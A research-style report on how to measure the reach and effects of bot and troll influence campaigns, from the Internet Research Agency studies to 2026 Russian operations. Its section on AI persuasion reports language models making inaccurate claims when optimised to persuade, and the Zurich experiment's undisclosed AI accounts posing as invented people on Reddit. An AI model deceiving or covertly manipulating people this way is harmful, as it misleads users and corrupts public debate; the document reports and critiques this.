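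### What the platforms disclosed after 2016

The best-known figures for the Internet Research Agency's audience came from the platforms. In October 2017 Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, told the US Senate that content from the agency's Pages may have appeared in the feeds of about 126 million people. Facebook estimated that 29 million of them received the agency's posts directly and the rest received them because other users shared, liked or followed the Pages.

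The estimate counts everyone who had at least one of the agency's posts in their feed between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook could not tell whether they noticed it, and some would have received their first one months after the election. Stretch also said that the agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 items in people's feeds. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 200 items a day would come across one about every four months. That is an average, and on Twitter, exposure to the agency's posts was heavily concentrated among a few users.

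By the end of January 2018, Twitter had notified about 1.4 million people in the United States that they had followed one of the agency's accounts or had reposted, quoted, liked, replied to or mentioned one. People who had only read the posts got no notice, so the number exposed could have been much higher. But a follower might never have seen a post, and some of those who replied were presumably objecting. Facebook's figure is 90 times Twitter's, but the ratio doesn't measure the agency's relative reach on the two platforms, because Facebook counted items placed in feeds and Twitter counted follows and active responses.

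Neither figure is mainly about bots, since the agency paid staff to run most of its personas. Twitter counted automated accounts separately, and in October 2017 it told the Senate that it had found 36,746 with some link to Russia that posted automatically about the election. Between 1 September and 15 November 2016 they wrote about 1.4 million tweets, a figure easily confused with the 1.4 million people. Those tweets made up 0.74 per cent of all election-related tweets but received only 0.33 per cent of the views, so the average automated tweet got less than half as many views as the average election tweet.

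Twitter later raised the number of accounts to 50,258. That total may be too high, because the company's test for a Russian link was broad enough to include an ordinary person with Cyrillic letters in their name. Twitter may also have missed accounts that hid their origin, and it had an interest in reporting a small problem. Still, this is one of the few bot counts based on actual views, and it fits the pattern in the worked example.

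### The case for a large reach and the case for a small one

Most researchers can't see who viewed a post, so they study who reposted, answered or mentioned whom. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known case for a large effect. It examined about 14 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 that linked to 400,000 articles on unreliable websites. The 6 per cent of accounts that Botometer classed as bots had posted 31 per cent of the tweets.

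The more important finding was that bots were especially common among the accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds, before it had become popular. They also mentioned users with many followers, apparently to get them to repost it. People did most of the later sharing, and they reposted articles from bots about as readily as from other people.

Bots' share of views could be a poor measure of their influence if they work by reaching people who then spread their posts. A bot's post might get only ten views, but the bot would have mattered a great deal if one viewer was a celebrity who reposted it to a million followers. It is hard to tell whether this happened often. Bots that post every new article from a site will be among the first to share the ones that later become popular, even if they had nothing to do with the articles' success. A website's own automatic feed would also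 post them in the first few seconds.

*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) describes a similar tactic in nearly four million tweets about Catalonia's independence referendum of 1 October 2017, which Spain's courts had declared illegal. The accounts the researchers classed as bots were on the edges of the network and few people interacted with them, but these accounts directed their posts at influential people on both sides. Supporters of independence received more of the violent and negative messages.

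The researchers recorded interactions such as reposts, replies and mentions, which do not directly measure exposure, despite the paper's title. An influential person may get thousands of mentions during a crisis and read hardly any of them. The study is therefore better evidence of what the accounts were trying to do than of what people saw.

In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021) compared bots with other accounts, using tweets about the Catalan referendum and France's 2018 yellow-vest protests, along with data on the websites people visited. Verified accounts, which then belonged mainly to news outlets, politicians and other public figures, were much more visible than unverified bots. But the bots got more attention than ordinary unverified people did.

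People often overlook the second finding when they cite this paper as evidence that bots don't matter. The paper's results are compatible with the earlier Catalan study, which De Domenico co-wrote. A bot can be much less visible than a national newspaper and still be more visible than a typical voter, or get a message to someone influential.

All three studies depend on contested bot labels, which a program assigned and no platform or court had confirmed. Shao and colleagues' 31 per cent could be badly wrong, since each very active person whom Botometer mistook for a bot would add many tweets to the bots' total. The finding that bots got more attention than ordinary people could be wrong for the same reason. The finding about verified accounts is more reliable, because Twitter's badge identified one of the two groups being compared.

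The confirmed evidence from Catalonia is on a much smaller scale. In 2019 Twitter announced it had removed 130 fake accounts that mostly posted about the referendum, and connected them to Esquerra Republicana de Catalunya, a party that supports independence. There could have been many more, but the company claimed to have evidence only for these.

### How far coordinated accounts carry a post

Researchers have recently tried to estimate how much a known set of accounts contributes to the spread of posts. In the main 2026 study, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues started with cascades, the branching chains of reposts that follow from a single post. Twitter's data link every repost directly to the original author, so the researchers had to guess the real paths. They assumed that each person had reposted from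 the most recent reposter they followed.

For each cascade, the researchers counted the ordinary accounts that had reposted directly from a coordinated one. They divided this count by the highest that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved from the best positions in that cascade. If 12 ordinary accounts reposted directly from ten coordinated ones, and the ten best positions would have produced 120 such reposts, the score is 12 ÷ 120, or 10 per cent.

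Di Marco and colleagues applied this to 4,116 cascades from Britain's 2019 general election. Some small cascades with few coordinated accounts scored high, but the typical score fell to about 10 per cent in the larger cascades.

A score of 10 per cent does not mean that coordinated accounts caused 10 per cent of the spread. If the cascade in the example contained 1,000 accounts, the 12 direct reposts would be 1.2 per cent of it. The score also excludes anyone further down the chain, so it understates the coordinated accounts' influence. A score of 100 per cent may be an unfair standard, because the best positions will often include the original author's, which accounts that only repost can't occupy.

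The second part of the study used networks that Twitter had identified as state-backed operations. In a simulation, each of the operation's accounts started with a message and had a 30 per cent chance of passing it to each account that had reposted its posts. Every account that received the message had the same chance of passing it on, until it stopped spreading. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times for each network and compared the results with those from two other starting groups of the same size, one of well-connected accounts and one of random accounts.

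The operations usually beat the random accounts and were often close to the well-connected ones. Most of the Iranian operations did better than the well-connected accounts, as did Ecuador's and Cuba's, while those from Russia, China and Thailand generally did worse. Replacing the 30 per cent with any figure from 10 to 90 per cent made little difference to the ranking.

The two groups of accounts were very different, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the British ones. A program had picked out the British accounts because they behaved alike, so many of them may have been sincere party supporters. Twitter had identified the state-backed accounts as parts of an operation. The choice of method probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because when Di Marco and colleagues built cascades from the state-backed networks and scored them by the first method, most of the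 scores were high.

The simulation measures an operation's potential within one network, which may not represent a country's whole debate well. The researchers built each network from the operation's own accounts and others that used the same hashtags at the same time. In the network for the United Arab Emirates, 2,148 of the 5,875 accounts belonged to the operation. It is much easier to be central in that network than in national politics. Some of the accounts that reposted were also fake.

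Neither method estimates how many people would have seen the posts without the coordinated accounts. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people reposted because a fake account's repost showed them the post or made it look popular.

### Inflated views before the 2026 midterms

Operators can inflate a platform's own view counter, so it is not a reliable substitute for this modelling. In September 2026 a Russian network known as Matryoshka began posting AI-made videos on X in which celebrities appeared to attack the Democratic Party. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 of the videos, which all carried CNN's logo and showed well-known actors who supposedly could no longer vote for Democrats.

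The posts displayed tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found an "army of bots" inflating the numbers. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, reports that a post could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more, with almost no likes or reposts.

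A post that has found a real audience normally keeps collecting some views as people wake up, search or see a friend's repost, and at least a few viewers react. An abrupt stop suggests that someone ordered a fixed number of views. At the NATO centre's prices, 200,000 fake views would cost around €22. The view counter can't show how many real people saw such a post, which could be anything from a handful to many thousands.

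An operation can also inflate its engagement instead of its views. Before the 2024 US election, none of the fake videos of election fraud in DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) had reached 7,000 views, but some had more than 100 likes and reposts, nearly all from a bot network that also promoted cryptocurrency. One post had 291 likes but no replies or reposts. Checking only for high views and few likes would have missed this operation.

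Fake reactions can be spread across many accounts, so investigators also cannot rely on finding a few hyperactive ones. In a later round of its experiments with bought engagement, NATO StratCom COE received more than 100,000 fake reactions from over 30,000 accounts, or about three per account. Platforms removed just over half of the accounts it identified, the highest rate in the series so far.

High view counts can be genuine. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) found at least 24 TikTok accounts whose hundreds of videos had received millions of views. Given how TikTok recommends videos, those views could plausibly have come from real people. But the audience may not be very large, because the views were spread over so many videos. For example, five million views of 500 videos would average 10,000 each, and many could come from repeat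 viewers.

Another Russian operation, Storm-1516, posted videos on 20 October 2026 that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. Meduza reports that one post received more than 1.3 million views. Whether that number is worrying depends on how quickly the views arrived, who reposted the video, and whether the viewers were in Texas.

### Nimmo's breakout scale

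Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations who then worked at Graphika, proposed a different approach in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Instead of estimating the size of an audience, investigators record where the material has travelled. A "breakout" occurs when it moves beyond the community where the operators first posted it and other people begin to spread it. The scale has six categories:

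| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, without a breakout |
| 2 | It breaks out on one platform, or appears on several without breaking out |
| 3 | It breaks out several times on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks repeat it |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

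The scale is useful early in an investigation because it requires no private data. Inflated numbers also do not raise the score, since 200,000 fake views do not amount to a breakout. OpenAI, where Nimmo later worked, reported in May 2024 that none of the five operations it had just disrupted scored higher than 2.

Many of the networks found in 2026 would also score low. The 200 X accounts that attacked American data centres got little engagement, which suggests Category 1. Alethea found little authentic engagement with the October Doppelgänger wave, which belongs in Category 1 if only X counts, or Category 2 if its cloned news sites count as further platforms. The wave's huge number of posts does not affect its score.

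One successful story can move an operation up the scale. Members of the US Congress repeated the false story that Ukraine's president had bought yachts, which puts that story in Category 5. An average across all of an operation's posts can therefore hide the one that mattered. In *Here Comes the Russian Attack on the Midterms* (2026), the journalist David Corn suggests that operators release many absurd stories to see which ones real people adopt. This is his hunch, but it would explain why they continue when so many stories fail.

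A high category does not necessarily mean a large audience. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency used two Facebook Pages to organise opposing protests outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and real people came to both. Only dozens took part, but the protests were a concrete action, so the operation qualifies for Category 6. A false story that a million people saw on one platform could score no higher than 2. The scale therefore helps in deciding which operation deserves attention first, but a category can't be converted into a number of voters.

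Scoring Category 4 takes some judgement. Many news organisations reported on the Matryoshka videos to expose them. Counting that coverage as a breakout would give almost every well-known operation a high score, but ignoring it would leave out people who first heard the false claim from a debunking.

### What researchers can obtain now

The free Twitter data used in the cascade and network studies generally did not include view counts for other people's tweets. Twitter began displaying view counts in December 2022, a few months before it ended free access. Outsiders can now read the counter on any public post on X, but collecting millions of these counts is expensive.

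In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many journalists and academics used to follow public Facebook posts. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts for many public posts, but researchers must apply for access and work within a restricted system. Like TikTok's programme for academics, the library doesn't identify viewers, so researchers can't use it to separate people from bots or count each person once.

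The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms. The first requires platforms to give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public, such as posts and the counts displayed with them, for work on risks to the EU, including harm to elections. Compliance has been poor. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

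The second route, open since 29 October 2025, covers data that isn't public. Researchers apply through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must comply, though it can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if release would endanger security or trade secrets. Under the rules, researchers may request, for example, records of what individual users saw and how they reacted.

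With such records and a list of an operation's accounts, a researcher could count the distinct users who saw its posts, find out how many lived in the country that was voting, and check whether a few users received most of the exposures. But the research has to concern risks in the EU, so a study of Hungary's election would qualify more easily than one of the US midterms.

Researchers can also recruit volunteers who install tracking software or donate their account histories. TikTok, for example, lets users download a list of the videos they have watched. These records give a much better picture of what each volunteer saw than a public counter does, but measuring rare exposures requires very large samples, as it does on WhatsApp.

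Even full access to a platform's records would leave some uncertainty about reach. The measurement depends on the company having kept data on accounts it removed, and its list of viewers will include any bots it failed to detect.

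## Testing whether exposure changed opinions or votes

Even a complete list of the people who saw an operation's posts would not show whether the posts changed anyone's mind. Comparing those people with others who didn't see the posts can show a large difference even when the posts had no effect.

### Why exposed and unexposed people differ

Suppose that 1,000 social media users include 200 strong supporters of a party, 95 per cent of whom will vote for it, and 800 other people, 45 per cent of whom will. A bot network promotes the party. Its posts reach 60 per cent of the strong supporters but only 10 per cent of the others, and they change nobody's vote:

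| | Saw the posts | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong supporters | 120 | 80 |
| Other people | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |
| Voted for the party | 150 (75%) | 400 (50%) |

People who saw the posts were 25 percentage points more likely to vote for the party, entirely because its supporters were more likely to see them. Partisans follow accounts that repost partisan material, and recommendation systems show people more of what they have already reacted to.

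The Internet Research Agency's audience in 2016 was lopsided in this way. Badawy, Addawood and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing the 2016 Russian IRA Influence Campaign*, studied 13 million election-related posts and found that conservatives who reposted the agency's accounts produced about eight times as many tweets as liberals who did. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, found that reposting patterns in more than 500 million tweets about the 2020 US election tracked the results state by state. People tend to repost the side they vote for, so such patterns would exist without any bots.

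Researchers can remove part of the problem by questioning the same people twice and studying how their answers change. A lifelong Republican who is just as Republican in the second survey counts as unchanged, however many posts they saw. This doesn't help with people who were already moving towards a candidate and began following his supporters for that reason. A randomised experiment would help with them, but sending fake political messages to voters during a campaign would be unethical.

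### Two studies of the agency's audience

In the two most important studies, researchers questioned the same people more than once. The studies are *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) and *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023).

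| | Bail and colleagues | Eady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week | 1,496 Twitter users, roughly matching the voting-age public |
| Period | October to November 2017 | April to November 2016 |
| Measure of contact | Interacting with an agency account, or following someone who mentioned one | Having an agency post in the feed |
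| Outcomes | Six political attitudes and behaviours | Views on issues, perceived polarisation and vote choice |
| Finding | No significant effect | No meaningful relationship |

Twitter gave Bail and colleagues a confidential list of 4,256 agency accounts, which they matched to the records of people who had agreed to share their Twitter names. About 19 per cent of the sample had interacted with the agency. The researchers left out anyone who had done so before the first survey, so their main comparison was between 44 people whose first contact came in the month between the surveys and 1,106 people with none.

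Two of the six outcomes measured hostility between the parties. People rated the other party from 0 to 100, and said how they would feel about working with its members or having one marry into the family. Two more measured how liberal or conservative people were. The last two, taken from Twitter, were the number of political accounts each person followed and the share of those accounts that belonged to their own side.

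With only 44 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). If changes in the 0-to-100 rating had a standard deviation of 20 points, a true average shift of six points would have had only about an even chance of being statistically significant. The team's more complex model may have done somewhat better.

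Bail and colleagues therefore ran a second test covering February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had contact, 67 of them at least three times. They again found no effect, and the margin of error for the 213 would be about half as large as in the first test. But the only outcome available for the whole period was people's position on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, and someone could switch candidates without changing position on that scale.

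Most people who interacted with the agency's accounts had one-sided networks and a strong interest in politics, so they would have been hard to polarise further. For those who had any contact with the accounts, it made up only about 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and reposts.

The study provides little evidence about the 2016 election. It began almost a year after the vote, by which time Twitter's suspensions had cut the number of agency accounts active each day from about 300 to 100. It also excluded independents and didn't measure voting.

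### What Eady and colleagues found about 2016

During the 2016 campaign, the polling company YouGov questioned people for Eady and colleagues three times between April and the end of October, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. Eady and colleagues also collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and searched them for posts by accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

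About 63 per cent of the sample had at least one agency post in their feeds, which would correspond to some 32 million Americans. But 1 per cent of the sample received 70 per cent of the exposures, and 10 per cent received 98 per cent. The study's totals imply that the top 1 per cent, about 15 of the 1,496 people, had roughly 30,000 agency posts each in their feeds, or well over 100 a day. They must have followed very busy accounts, and they can't have read everything. The researchers could tell which posts were available to each person but not which ones appeared on the screen.

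In the last month of the campaign, the average person's feed contained about four agency posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The median number of agency posts was zero. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many agency posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most of the agency posts appeared because an ordinary account the person followed had reposted them.

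Eady and colleagues compared each person's views in April with their views just before the election. The questions covered general ideology and eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and a ban on Muslims entering the country. People also placed both candidates on the same scales, so the researchers could check whether they now saw the candidates as further apart. Exposure was not associated with a shift towards Trump's positions or with greater perceived polarisation.

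For voting, the researchers compared each person's preference between Trump and Clinton in April with the vote that person reported in November. They then used their model to estimate how the votes would have differed if nobody had seen any agency posts. They estimated that exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's support, with a 90 per cent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

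### What a null result rules out

A study that finds "no effect" may have shown that any effect is tiny, or it may have been too small to detect one. Readers can tell which from the confidence interval around its estimate. An interval from −1 to +1 percentage points is good evidence that any effect was small. One from −15 to +15 also includes zero, but it leaves open a large effect in either direction.

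Eady and colleagues report a fairly narrow interval for the effect on voting. If their model is right, the agency's tweets are very unlikely to have moved a net 2 per cent of the sample to Trump. The data are compatible with no effect, with a net gain for Trump of up to about eight people in every 1,000, and with a net gain for Clinton of up to slightly more than that.

Eight in 1,000 could matter in a close election. Eady and colleagues point out that Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 percentage points, almost the same as the top of the interval, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A switch from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, which makes the possible effect larger. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, though, so the effect on the whole electorate would be smaller.

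For 17 of 18 outcomes measuring people's views on issues, the researchers could also rule out a relationship with exposure larger than 0.2 standard deviations. This limit is loose, because a large experiment that they cite found that targeted issue advertising moved opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The agency's posts could have been several times as persuasive as those advertisements without this test detecting it.

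An interval covers only the uncertainty from chance. If agency posts mostly reached people who were already moving towards Trump, the estimate would be too high, and if they mostly reached people who had no further to move, it would be too low. Eady and colleagues say they can't confidently call their results causal. An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people, and this one depends heavily on a small group of strong Republicans. The posts could have affected wavering Democrats differently, but few of them saw any.

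Some critics objected to the choice of platform. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the Esquire writer Jack Holmes, who compared studying Twitter to studying "a minor stream" to learn about the Mississippi. Facebook did have about 3.5 times as many American users, but the agency posted more than 57,000 times on Twitter in 2016 and only 2,400 times on Facebook, according to figures cited by Bail and colleagues. Neither study can establish what happened on Facebook or Instagram.

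Both studies also depend on Twitter's list of agency accounts, which outsiders can't fully check, and the findings on voting depend on people reporting their votes accurately. Both studies cover a foreign troll farm more than bots. A domestic network that understood local politics might be more effective.

### The link between trolls and polls

Damian Ruck and his team reached a more worrying conclusion in 2019, using national totals instead of data on individuals. They used a method called vector autoregression to test whether reposts and likes of the agency's tweets helped predict each week's polls better than earlier polls alone. Adding them improved the prediction for Trump, whose polls tended to rise about a week after the agency's reposts did, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*. Every 25,000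 reposts went with a gain of about 1 per cent. Clinton's polls showed no such pattern.

The order of events is some evidence of influence, because a rise in the polls can't cause reposts a week earlier. Ruck also reports that the link remained when the team allowed for the popularity of Trump's own Twitter account. But the reposts could have come first without causing the rise. News that pleased Republicans could have produced reposts within hours and higher poll numbers a week later, when pollsters had finished their interviews.

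Boehm (2019) makes this objection in *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent*, mostly by quoting the study's own cautions. Ruck's team wrote that they were testing "prediction, not causality" and that 25,000 reposts were unlikely to have moved 1 per cent of the electorate on their own. About 137 million people voted, so each repost would have had to win over about 55 voters. Boehm adds that one of the main peaks in both series came around the Republican convention, when a candidate normally gains in the polls and his supporters are busy online.

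The lack of any link with Clinton's polls also fits Boehm's explanation. If Republicans who had preferred other candidates were coming round to Trump as the election approached, his numbers would rise and hers would barely change. Much of the agency's material attacked her, so her support might have been expected to fall if the tweets had been changing minds. Ruck thinks the tweets may have mobilised conservatives, but says it is still unknown whether they affected the result.

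### Jamieson's case for 2016

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a professor of communication at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best-known argument that Russia changed the result. In PBS NewsHour's *Why this author says it's highly probable Russian interference swung the 2016*, an interview about her book *Cyberwar*, she calls this "highly probable" but not certain.

Jamieson's argument combines the agency's posts with the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats. Research on earlier campaigns, including her own on 2000 and 2008, found that a small number of votes shift when voters hear more negative messages about one candidate than about the other. In 2016 the trolls made social media more hostile to Clinton, and the stolen emails made news coverage more hostile to her. A small shift would have been enough to change the result, because Trump owed his victory to about 78,000 votes,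 according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *In 'Cyberwar,' Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump's Victory*.

According to the New York Journal of Books review of Jamieson's *Cyberwar*, her conditions for the trolls' efforts to have worked include that they were extensive, persuasive and well targeted, and that they concentrated on groups Trump needed to mobilise or discourage. She told PBS that the trolls had suitable messages and a lot of exposure, but that nobody could be sure they had reached the right voters in the three decisive states, and she called the case on that point "tentative".

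*The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, argues that there were few votes to win. A careful observer could probably have predicted most people's votes at the start of 2016, and political scientists generally think that rival campaigns largely cancel each other out. The agency's posts were also a tiny fraction of what people saw. In figures from Eady and colleagues, several of whom work at the same centre, four agency posts a day made up less than 3 per cent of the combined total from the agency, news organisations and politicians, so removing them would hardly have changed the balance of messages.

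This is a strong reply to the argument about trolls but a weaker one to the argument about hacking, because that study would have counted news coverage of the stolen emails as ordinary journalism. Jamieson's argument about the emails depends on how they changed what journalists covered, which is a different kind of effect and has little to do with bots.

Supporters of her view also point to people who decided late. Ruck notes that 13 per cent of voters decided in the last week, when the agency was especially active, and that most of them chose Trump. But on 28 October, eleven days before the election, the director of the FBI announced that the bureau was reviewing newly found emails connected with Clinton. It is almost impossible to separate two possible causes so close together using national figures.

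### Testing the trolls' days off

*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022) looks at Russian public holidays, which should change the agency's activity without otherwise affecting American politics. The agency's English-language tweets fell by 35 per cent on these days, when its staff were presumably at home. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Democrats' implied chance of winning the 2016 election was about one percentage point higher on the holidays, and the Republicans' was about one point lower.

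The design is clever because it is hard to see why Russia's Victory Day would affect American betting except through Russian interference. It avoids the bias that arises because users choose which accounts to follow, and it could detect effects that spread beyond Twitter. Almond and colleagues consider the result consistent with successful interference.

But it depends on only 15 holidays between November 2014 and November 2016, many of them long before the parties chose their candidates. With so few, other events on the same dates can affect the average. One of the holidays, 8 March 2016, was also the day of the Michigan primaries. The researchers found no detectable effect of the holidays on the general mood of tweets, the stock market or betting on the 2020 election, so the 2016 odds are the exception among several outcomes they examined.

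Betting prices are also an indirect measure of votes. They reflect what traders think will happen, and traders may react to that day's mood on Twitter without anybody changing their vote. It would be surprising if one day with a third fewer agency tweets had changed the real chance of a Democratic victory by a full percentage point.

Almond and colleagues also discuss *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020), which examined people in the year after an agency account first contacted them. Dutta and colleagues found changes in how often these people tweeted and in the mood of their tweets, but did not set out to establish causality. The agency may well have contacted people who were already becoming more active.

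### Experiments on AI persuasion

Language models have made randomised experiments on political persuasion easier, because a researcher can assign volunteers to talk to a chatbot and compare them with a control group. Two large studies published in December 2025 both found bigger effects than political advertising usually has.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations that averaged about nine minutes. In a typical version of the experiment, people moved about nine points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. A model the researchers had optimised for persuasion moved people about 16 points, or about 26 if they had disagreed at the start.

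Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The most successful approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but in the most persuasive set-up nearly 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

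When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. A nine-point shift would therefore have shrunk to between three and four points, still an unusually lasting effect for a single conversation.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested conversations about candidates in real elections. They assigned people at random to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates:

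| Election | Participants | Shift among people who favoured the other candidate, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 points towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times as large as the effect of video advertisements tested in earlier US elections. The effects may have been smaller in the US because people had already firmly made up their minds about two very well-known candidates. Here too the chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and they became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use any. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims.

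A ten-point shift in this table does not mean that 10 per cent of people changed their votes. Somebody who moves from 20 to 30 on a scale of support for a candidate will probably still vote for the opponent.

### A long conversation and a passing reply

Participants in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics for pay. Someone scrolling past a bot's reply has made no such agreement and may not finish reading it. Attention probably matters more than the conversation itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were between 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the effect, but among people paid to read it.

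If 500 of the 100,000 people who see a bot's reply go on to have a full conversation with it and move by nine points on average, the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.045 points, assuming the reply has no effect on anyone else. If 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, the average shift falls to 0.018 points.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting people to take part. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them, a less dramatic result than Lin and colleagues reported. They estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, but thought campaigns could expand traditional methods much more easily.

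The known political bots are poorly suited to this kind of persuasion. The Clemson network, for example, mostly posted short opinions and never answered replies.

The experiments could underestimate the effect of some future operations. A persona that chats with someone about football for months might earn more trust than a chatbot does in nine minutes. The people in the candidate experiments also knew they were talking to an AI. But the persona would still have to keep the person's attention, and in a real campaign the other side would be trying to persuade them too.

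### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to test AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They gave some accounts invented identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In some cases, they first used another AI model to guess the original poster's age, sex, location and politics from past posts.

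The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and neither the moderators nor the users had agreed to take part in the experiment. When the moderators made it public in April 2025, they called it psychological manipulation. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish the study.

A short draft that had already circulated reported that the AI comments earned between three and six times as many "deltas" as human ones. Users award a delta to a comment that has changed their view. The draft never went through peer review, and outsiders can't check the data, yet people often repeat the result as proof that bots are several times as persuasive as humans.

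The comparison was also uneven because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to AI or human commenters, and the human average included hastily written single sentences. When a persona claimed to have suffered a trauma, the invented experience may have persuaded readers more than the argument did. AI could also have written some of the "human" comments and awarded some of the deltas.

A delta is also a poor measure of political persuasion. It can mean that someone conceded one small point, and the researchers did not find out whether the change lasted or affected a vote. People who award deltas have asked strangers to change their minds, unlike most people who open a hashtag about a referendum.

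## Testing for other effects: what people discuss, and what they think others believe

Surveys of people who had the Internet Research Agency's posts in their feeds found no meaningful change in their opinions or votes. But the agency may not have needed to change anyone's mind, because a campaign could also succeed by changing what people discuss, making a minority view look popular, weakening ties between activists, or leading people to suspect that their opponents are fake.

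These ideas are plausible, but they can make a theory impossible to disprove, because someone can always propose a subtler effect when a test of persuasion fails. Each claimed effect therefore needs to be measured separately. *From Panic to Policy* (2024) notes that researchers still disagree about whether foreign propaganda works, and argues that foreign governments probably understand its effects no better than researchers do.

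### Competing for attention

Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, assume that operations work by making ideas more or less prominent. In their model, an idea's prominence is its strength divided by the combined strength of all the ideas competing for attention on a topic. Suppose that one idea has a strength of 20 and its rivals have 80, so it gets 20 per cent of the attention. An operator can change that share in four ways:

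| Tactic | Idea's new share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the idea | 40 ÷ 120 = 33% | Internet Research Agency accounts posed as local news feeds and favoured real stories that made the world look dangerous |
| Weaken its rivals | 20 ÷ 60 = 33% | In 2022, Russian accounts "debunked" Ukrainian fakes that had never circulated |
| Weaken the idea | 10 ÷ 90 = 11% | Chinese accounts reportedly filled #GenocideGames, a hashtag about the Uyghurs, with unrelated posts |
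| Strengthen its rivals | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% | Chinese accounts used #StopAsianHate to discredit a virologist who blamed a Chinese laboratory for Covid-19 |

None of these tactics requires anyone to change their opinion. The examples show that operators have tried them, but not how much attention moved.

### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

The best measurement so far is *State-sponsored agenda setting*, which Darren Linvill, Patrick Warren and colleagues at Clemson University published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. It concerns Storm-1516, the Russian operation that later accused James Talarico of sexual assault. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes the operation as publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence.

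The researchers followed 11 false stories about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. In one, he owned a villa in Egypt, and in another, she spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Linvill and Warren, Linvill describes how the operation launders such a story. It invents the story and puts it online. Influencers then introduce it to communities that want to believe it. Finally, real people repeat it without knowing where it came from.

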